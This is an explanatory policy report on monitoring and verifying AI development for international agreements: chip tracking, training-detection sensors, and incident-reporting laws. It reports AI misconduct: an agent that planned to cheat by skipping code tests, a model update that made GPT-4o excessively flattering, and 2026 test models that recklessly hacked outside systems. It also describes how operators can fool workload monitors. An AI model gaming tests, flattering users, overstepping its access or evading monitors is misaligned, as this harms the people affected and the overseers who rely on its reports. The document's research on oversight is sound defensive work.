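Production and trade figures cover the chips that satellites miss. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates total sales or shipments of the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with domestic production data to estimate that, since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

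These national totals don't show which building a chip went to or who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it either, because many machines are available remotely through cloud services. A developer in one country can train a model on chips counted in another country's imports.

Trade records can also point to chips that governments never licensed, when the exporter's figures don't match the importer's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap isn't proof of smuggling, but it would give an investigator a lead.

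The total is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about the share of smuggling that is ever discovered, which the researchers put at anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

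### The footprint of one training run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run whose size outsiders have estimated. Suppose a company does a run of this size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

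5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second

5.8 × 10^19 ÷ 4 × 10^14 per chip ≈ 145,000 chips

145,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 200 megawatts

That is a quarter of San Diego's average demand. A single site of this size would be about twice Epoch AI's usual threshold for inclusion. A competent analyst who knew roughly where to look should find it. The newest runs may well be larger, since Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

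The calculation is less informative in reverse, from a site's power to its computation. If an analyst estimates a site at 200 megawatts and may be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, its true power draw is between about 143 and 280 megawatts. On the same assumptions, it holds between 100,000 and 200,000 chips and could perform between 3.5 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Guessing the wrong generation of chip would add to the error. The estimate gives a rough upper limit on what the site could train in that time, which is useful for checking an agreement, but no lower limit, because the site may not be training anything.

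Colossus 2 illustrates the problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. If each delivered the speed assumed above, the whole site could complete the run in 13 days, or about an eighth of it could do so in 100 days while the rest did other work. If the site was busy throughout, even its electricity use might be much the same in both cases.

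Such sharing is already normal. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, owns the chips at Colossus 2, and Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor use them as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. The terms of sharing at a particular site are often secret.

A large AI data centre does not necessarily serve a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Those developers' research also includes more than large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, as saying that the companies use a lot of compute for experiments to find out which training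 methods work best.

### Why seismologists can tell more

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compression waves and relatively weak shear and surface waves. Seismologists can use the same recordings that reveal an event to help identify it. They can compare the wave types, and they can often rule out an explosion because the source is too deep for anyone to have drilled there.

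The recordings couldn't settle the cause of the very small events in China in June 2020. Recordings of larger events can contain clues to their cause, but a data centre's total electricity use doesn't show what the electricity was used for, however large the total. A megawatt-hour used for training produces the same heat as one used for answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Readings taken every second might reveal more, but would generally need instruments at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying a chip's work by its power use would be difficult if a state tried to mislead observers.

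Satellite surveillance of test sites is a closer nuclear parallel. Wasil and colleagues cite researchers at the Open Nuclear Network who used commercial images to find new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The images showed maintenance and possible expansion, but couldn't establish whether China would carry out a test. Images of data centres similarly give evidence of capacity and preparation, but AI has no equivalent of the seismometers that would detect a nuclear test.

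### Smaller sites, better methods and more inference

The worked example put all 145,000 chips in one place, but developers already have commercial reasons to spread training across several sites. Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres, and Epoch AI expects that developers might use more clusters to keep scaling up training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and far too little to stand out among ordinary data centres.

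Chips still appear in production records when a run is divided between sites. This is the main reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. But the trade evidence is too uncertain to be enough by itself. Even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is twice the number of chips in the worked example.

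More efficient algorithms and chips shrink the footprint itself. The same work cites one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and another that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued for two years, a developer could match the model from the 200-megawatt run with about 9 megawatts. A treaty that covered only sites above a fixed size would soon fail to cover the capabilities it was written to control.

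The largest projects are becoming easier to see, though. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When it launched its data-centre database in late 2025, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. Outside observation therefore suits an agreement about the leading developers much better than one that tries to keep everyone from gaining a particular capability. Even for the leaders, size is an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer reports that Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any other model, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

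The shift of compute towards inference also makes a large data centre weaker evidence that somebody is training a large model, since it may be serving users instead. If the danger comes from using a model that already exists, a monitor may need to watch much smaller machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a personal laptop can already run small models, and satellites cannot detect that.

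## What could instruments inside data centres record?

Instruments inside a data centre could help distinguish training from inference, which satellites and trade records cannot do. The nearest equivalent of an IMS station would be a power meter on the cables that feed the building, but researchers have so far tested this only on simulated data. Other candidates are the counters that AI chips already report, probes on the chips' own power cables, network taps, and signed records of what a chip has run.

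Host states also operate the test-ban network's seismic stations, but a false recording from one station would contradict recordings from others. No outside instruments record the computation inside a data centre, so its own instruments would have to be trustworthy by themselves, or it would need several kinds that an operator could not falsify all at once.

### Counters that chips already report

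Nvidia's chips constantly measure their own activity, and their owners can read the results with standard software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine of these measurements are enough to recognise training. They cover power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, and how fast data moves in and out. None of them shows the model, its code or its training data, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

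Training looks different from inference because it has an extra step. After a model processes a piece of text, the chip calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This step takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, so training needs roughly three times the energy of inference for the same amount of text.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training and using many kinds of AI model, as well as cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video rendering. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees, sorted 30-second stretches of data into AI training and everything else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time when operators acted in good faith. It was at least 99 per cent accurate on types of chip it had not been trained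 on, so one detector could serve many sites. But all the chips were Nvidia's, and a system that included China would also have to work on Huawei's.

Operators can disguise training as other work. When the disguise was unfamiliar and its designer had studied the detector, the detector's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. But it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that was spread over several chips. Spreading training this way is closer to what a treaty would address, although the experiments used no more than eight chips at a time.

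The bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters. A cheating operator could report invented values, or replay the readings from an approved job while running something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that no improvement to the classifier would help against this. Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to guarantee that nobody could alter the counters as the software read them, that the chip would sign its readings so nobody could replace or replay them, and that inspectors could confirm the monitoring software was the approved version.

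Current chips do not provide these guarantees. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, even on an H100. The counters are more useful when the suspect is a cloud company's customer, who does not control the software that reads them. But a monitoring body would then have to trust the cloud company.

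Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters by sending the chip a task and timing its answer. The four tasks are a search through many possible solutions, a calculation whose steps must happen in order, a large matrix multiplication, and a check that a block of random data is still in the chip's own memory. The memory check relies on the extra time needed to fetch the data from elsewhere. The chip answered the search task more slowly when it was also running a language model, and a larger model caused a longer delay. The timings show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing, and the researchers offer them as indicators rather than proof.

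### Most alarms could be false

Even if an operator could not tamper with the counters, a detector with 98.2 per cent accuracy would produce mostly false alarms if undeclared training were rare. Suppose a monitoring body receives one record for each of 10,000 computing jobs, 100 of which are undeclared training, and the detector is right 98.2 per cent of the time for both training and other work. It would correctly flag about 98 of the undeclared training jobs and wrongly flag about 178 of the others.

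Training caught: 100 × 0.982 ≈ 98

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.018 ≈ 178

Share of alarms that are real: 98 ÷ (98 + 178) ≈ 36 per cent

In this example, only about one alarm in three is real if the detector is equally accurate on training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9 per cent of training but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. With the same 10,000 records, 100 of them training, it would catch 99 cases and raise 303 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four would be real. In their own experiment, 97 per cent of the alarms were correct, because well over half of the runs were training.

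Investigators would need some other kind of evidence to check the flagged jobs, because a harmless job that looks like training in one test will probably look like training in the next. If the errors were random, a second test on new recordings would cut the 178 false alarms to about three. False alarms are a more delicate problem in a shared system, because every government would see the ones about its rivals.

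### Probes on the chips' power cables

An inspector who doesn't trust the counters could bring a separate instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables that supply power to an Nvidia H200 chip. The coil senses the cables' magnetic field, which changes with the current. The field is a side channel, a physical trace of a computation that an observer can measure from outside the chip.

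Researchers made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million samples a second, while a chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available AI models or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

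Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only the other three. The detectors caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three cases and between 48 and 88 per cent in the fourth, until they added a rule designed to catch that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, though a government might tolerate it.

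Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip and probe but gave the monitor no examples of training. The monitor learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else. In a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

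The chip was idle for most of those hours, so this is weak evidence about a busy data centre. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a large training run would produce more than 16,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine readings from many chips before it alerted anyone.

The method also depends on the recording containing only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and test the monitor from time to time with training they arrange themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, because in one check a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on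 other days. IMS stations also need regular calibration, but their operators don't have to record every permitted kind of ground motion first.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be scientific computing or training. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation. A body that leaves judgements to states could distribute such alarms, provided it also had the operators' declarations.

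### A meter on the whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip would take millions of instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training. An outside body would control the meter, which would need to take only about two readings a second.

The method relies on a rhythm in power use that appears when many chips train one model together. The chips all compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Inference for many separate users usually has no shared rhythm. In a real training run the rhythm speeds up and slows down, for example when chips overheat, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar technique that can follow a tone as its frequency changes.

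On simulated data, Kimpson and colleagues' detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. It also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a large training run, which amounts to about three false alarms a day at a site with no such runs. When they combined a whole day's evidence, they reduced the chance of a false alarm to roughly one in a thousand per day.

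They also simulated eight ways to hide training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

These figures depend on a mathematical model of how data centres use power, and the researchers had not checked the part that models inference against real measurements. Other regular loads, including some ordinary inference, could also trigger the detector, because it responds to a rhythm rather than to training itself. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the method on real training across many chips but do not yet have the equipment. Publicly funded computing centres could help by publishing recordings of known workloads.

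In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers now have such rates, but only for single chips and simulated buildings.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy needed for one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip can vary about 25-fold. Most of the variation comes from the format in which the chip stores numbers, though the values of the numbers also affect it. An operator can therefore use less energy for the declared work and put the saved energy towards other work, without raising the total.

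In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid computation equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity in this way, even though an inspector would have known the number format of the declared work. They calculated that the hidden amount could not exceed 116 per cent. The figure can be above 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They could lower the limit to 5.9 per cent only if the inspector reran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, and if the hidden work resembled one of two workloads they had measured. An antenna near the machines might pick up the clock speed from their electromagnetic emissions, but no such method is ready for use.

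A building's power meter might show that a large training run took place and when, but it could not show whether the run exceeded a limit set in FLOP. The meter would therefore be an incomplete substitute for an IMS seismic station, whose recordings let seismologists both detect an explosion and estimate its size.

### Network taps

A network tap copies or samples the data that pass along a cable. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and an inspector could compare this traffic with the traffic the declared work should produce. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both sides examine the taps before installation, so that neither has to trust the other's equipment. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware next to the chips for taps to capture all the traffic between them. Taps placed further away are easier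 to fit but miss more. If the traffic were encrypted, the inspector could not make the comparison unless the operator shared the keys.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would convert all passing data into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a separate facility for checking. The operator could not substitute other data, because its hash would not match. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the cluster.

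The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design could suit a shared system, because members could all hold the hashes while the data stayed with the operator. But members could use the hashes only to check data that the operator later handed over, so the hashes alone would not reveal that a training run had taken place.

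### Signed records from the chip

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about its identity or what it has run. Baker and colleagues describe certificates from a chip that would confirm that particular code and data had produced a particular model. A certificate could show much more than a power reading, because other instruments measure a chip from outside and its activity has to be inferred. Developers have already built a limited version. For monitoring, the hardware would also have to stop an operator from deleting a certificate or choosing not to create one.

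Today's chips are not secure enough for that. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia says its protected mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government with its own data centre could take as long as it needed to attempt such attacks. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

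Chinese inspectors would also have to rely on hardware designed by an American company to monitor American developers, and American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei's chips.

Secure counters would measure FLOP directly, which power meters cannot do. The H100 already counts operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions of such mechanisms. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

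### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with human sources in a six-layer scheme for verifying activities that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Only some of the layers would produce data that a central body could send to every state.

| Layer | What it provides | Use in a shared data stream |
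|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of computations | Good, once states trust the hardware |
| Network taps | Samples or hashes of network traffic | Hashes could be shared; the traffic itself is too sensitive |
| Analogue sensors | Readings of power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions | The most suitable, because the readings are continuous and the sensors can be standardised |
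| Whistleblower programmes | Employees' reports of violations | Poor; reports are occasional and could expose the source |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions | Poor; the body could share findings but not a continuous record |
| National intelligence | Intercepted signals, human sources and other secret information | Limited to what each state chooses to disclose |

In the sensor layer, inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on computers they trust, then use power readings to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. The experiments on A100 chips suggest that the power check could miss a lot of hidden work. Baker and colleagues themselves expect off-chip methods to have significant margins of error.

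They treat workload classification, the subject of most of the 2026 experiments, as only a supplement to the six layers. A classifier may show that a site is training a model, but it cannot tell permitted training from forbidden training. States could use its results to ask why a site that appears to be training had declared only inference. To check a rule about safety tests or training data, states would need access to the model or to records of how it was made.

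Baker and colleagues think that operators will probably be able to evade the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers need less preparation. GPT-4's developers listed 287 contributors and Gemini's listed 1,254, and any of these people might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that there may be fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the work.

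## How much would the system depend on companies' own reports?

A shared AI monitoring system could find large data centres and count most chips with little help from AI companies, but it would depend on them for almost everything else. Satellite images cannot show whether a model failed a safety test, and power use may look much the same whether a model is learning medicine or hacking. Several laws now require companies to report some of this information to authorities in a single American state or in the European Union, but none provides for sharing the reports with all countries.

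### What only the company knows

An outside analyst can estimate the largest training run a site could complete in a given time, but only the developer knows for certain how big the run was and what the model is for. A cloud company can see more than the analyst, but *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that the company can't tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

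*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government would need to know to keep a useful register of advanced models, including each model's size, the compute used to train and retrain it, the amount and source of its training data, its safety test results, and its protections against theft. Of these, only the compute leaves much of a trace outside the company. Developers would register each model before releasing it and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A model that a company kept for its own use would therefore stay off the register, however capable it was.

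Incidents inside a company are even harder to see. Some involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. When an agent does something harmful, investigators need the log of its actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack such records, because companies consider them sensitive.

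Sometimes even the company doesn't know what went wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

Companies can also delete the evidence before it is needed. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires logs for some systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must record each use of a tool or each change to the agent's memory. By contrast, the United States used a seismic recording more than five years old to accuse China of a nuclear test.

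### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

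Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

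California's SB 53 does not require companies to declare training runs. A company has to work out its FLOP total to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to report the figure to the state. When it releases a model, it must publish details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act into line with California's law. The main difference for monitoring is that New York requires faster reporting. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines, or has good reason to believe,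 that one has occurred. Illinois set the same deadline in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, and added a yearly independent audit from 2028.

The EU has the rule that comes closest to declaring a training run. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the reasoning is that developers plan large runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance. A notification can therefore arrive before training ends. Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission can also designate a model that no one has reported, though it would first have to learn that the model exists. Grok 4 used about 50 times the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission describes as under review.

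Companies with models above this threshold must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report depending on severity, four weeks between updates, and 60 days after the incident is resolved for a final report (Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the law firm BCLP, the shortest deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

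A separate EU duty applies to providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues note that these providers have had to report serious incidents since the same date. But a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main safety requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Who receives it |
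|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General |
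| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Models that reach or will reach 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office |

California and Illinois officials may forward incident reports to other state bodies and to the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which could arguably include a foreign regulator, but the office decides whether to share them. A shared system would therefore need new agreements to receive any of this information.

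All three state laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government. A military AI project might therefore never appear in the companies' reports, although rival states would want to know about it more than about any commercial chatbot.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were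 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Pustozerova and colleagues also mention a case at OpenAI.

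California's law probably didn't require a report of the incidents that Anthropic described. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the parameters set in training) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
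- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A break-in that hurts nobody and doesn't involve deceiving the developer doesn't clearly fit any of the four parts. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped. In the EU, an intrusion might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days.

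The public therefore learned more from voluntary disclosure than California's law would have guaranteed, which speaks well of the companies. But a monitoring system can't rely on every developer to volunteer information, especially if a developer's government wants it to stay quiet. Outsiders sometimes provide a check. British government testers reported an incident that isn't among Anthropic's four cases, and the owner of a hacked system may notice the intruder without being told.

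### Why companies might not report

Arms control history gives little reason to trust declarations alone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the treaty banning them, until defectors exposed the programme. That treaty has no inspectors and relies on what its members choose to share. In Iran's case, IAEA inspectors found violations only after an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002.

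AI companies face only small penalties for failing to report incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and negligible for the largest developers. An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

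In all three states, these fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, have a serious incident and face no such fine for hiding it.

The deadlines have a weakness too, because they start when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and report them later, without missing a deadline. The test-ban network avoids this delay because its primary seismic stations send data continuously.

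Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If they keep cutting the compute needed threefold each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under California's law. But from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company.

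Companies may also worry that prosecutors or victims will use a report against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. California keeps reports out of public view but doesn't promise immunity. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to read the definition of an incident as narrowly as possible.

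### A second report from the compute provider

Compute providers could file their own reports on the same training runs, based on their billing records and basic technical data. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares these providers to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to help governments stop money laundering.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Its provider's records show that the run used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. If each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total was 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the declared figure. An honest mistake is unlikely to be that large, and the developer could hide the difference only if the provider also falsified its records.

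The check is much weaker for the leading developers, where it matters most, because Google and Meta run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with their providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same rules to a company's internal use, so that no company can avoid them by claiming to have no customers. But a second report adds little when the same company writes both. Many countries would also need to adopt the proposal, or developers could move their training to places with looser rules.

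The United States began to build such a system under Executive Order 14110. The order would have made American providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order no longer applies. The three state laws put the duty to report on developers.

### Counting the chips

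A monitoring body could also compare companies' declarations with manufacturers' chip sales. Suppose manufacturers shipped 200,000 chips of one type to a country, and owners there declare 180,000 and document scrapping another 5,000. The remaining 15,000 chips would be unaccounted for.

200,000 − 180,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 chips missing

If the missing chips worked together for 100 days at the same speed as before, they could perform:

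15,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is five times the EU's notification threshold and about half of California's. The cluster would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 19 days and the California threshold of 10^26 after 193 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would need about 21 megawatts, so satellite analysts could easily miss it.

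The calculation needs accurate data because it subtracts one large number from another. If the shipment total could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 10,000 chips, the number missing is between 5,000 and 25,000. Even 5,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But if the total could be wrong by 10 per cent, there may be no missing chips. The trade estimates for China are far less certain than that, so a body using this method would need manufacturers to register each chip by serial number, as OHGOOD proposes.

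A shortfall in the chip count would not prove that anyone had trained a model. The chips might be in a warehouse, or an owner might have filled in a form incorrectly. Nuclear inspectors, who keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, also find gaps that turn out to be measurement errors. But a shortfall would give the monitoring body a reason to question the missing chips' last known owners.

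Even a perfect count would not show how owners use the chips they declare. If usage reports leave 10 per cent of the time on the 180,000 declared chips unaccounted for, that is equivalent to 18,000 chips running constantly, more than the number missing. A company might find it easier to hide a training run on registered hardware than to make thousands of chips disappear. A monitoring body would therefore need usage records as well as a chip register.

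### Auditors and employees

Chip counts and billing records don't cover a company's test results or internal incidents, but auditors could examine both. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including passages the company has removed from published documents. Although neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

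The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has followed its published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to search for incidents the company failed to report, although this is the most valuable thing an auditor could do for a monitoring system. The company must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it, and it may forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also mean that an international body would usually receive an auditor's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

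Few people can still be found who are able to audit frontier AI developers. A draft of SB 53 would have delayed yearly audits until 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow, and the final law has no such requirement. New York's legislators also dropped audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An international system would need enough auditors for every frontier developer, and both American and Chinese companies would have to be willing to let them in.

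Employees see more than auditors do, and they are there all year. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended protecting whistleblowers as a way to learn what companies don't publish.

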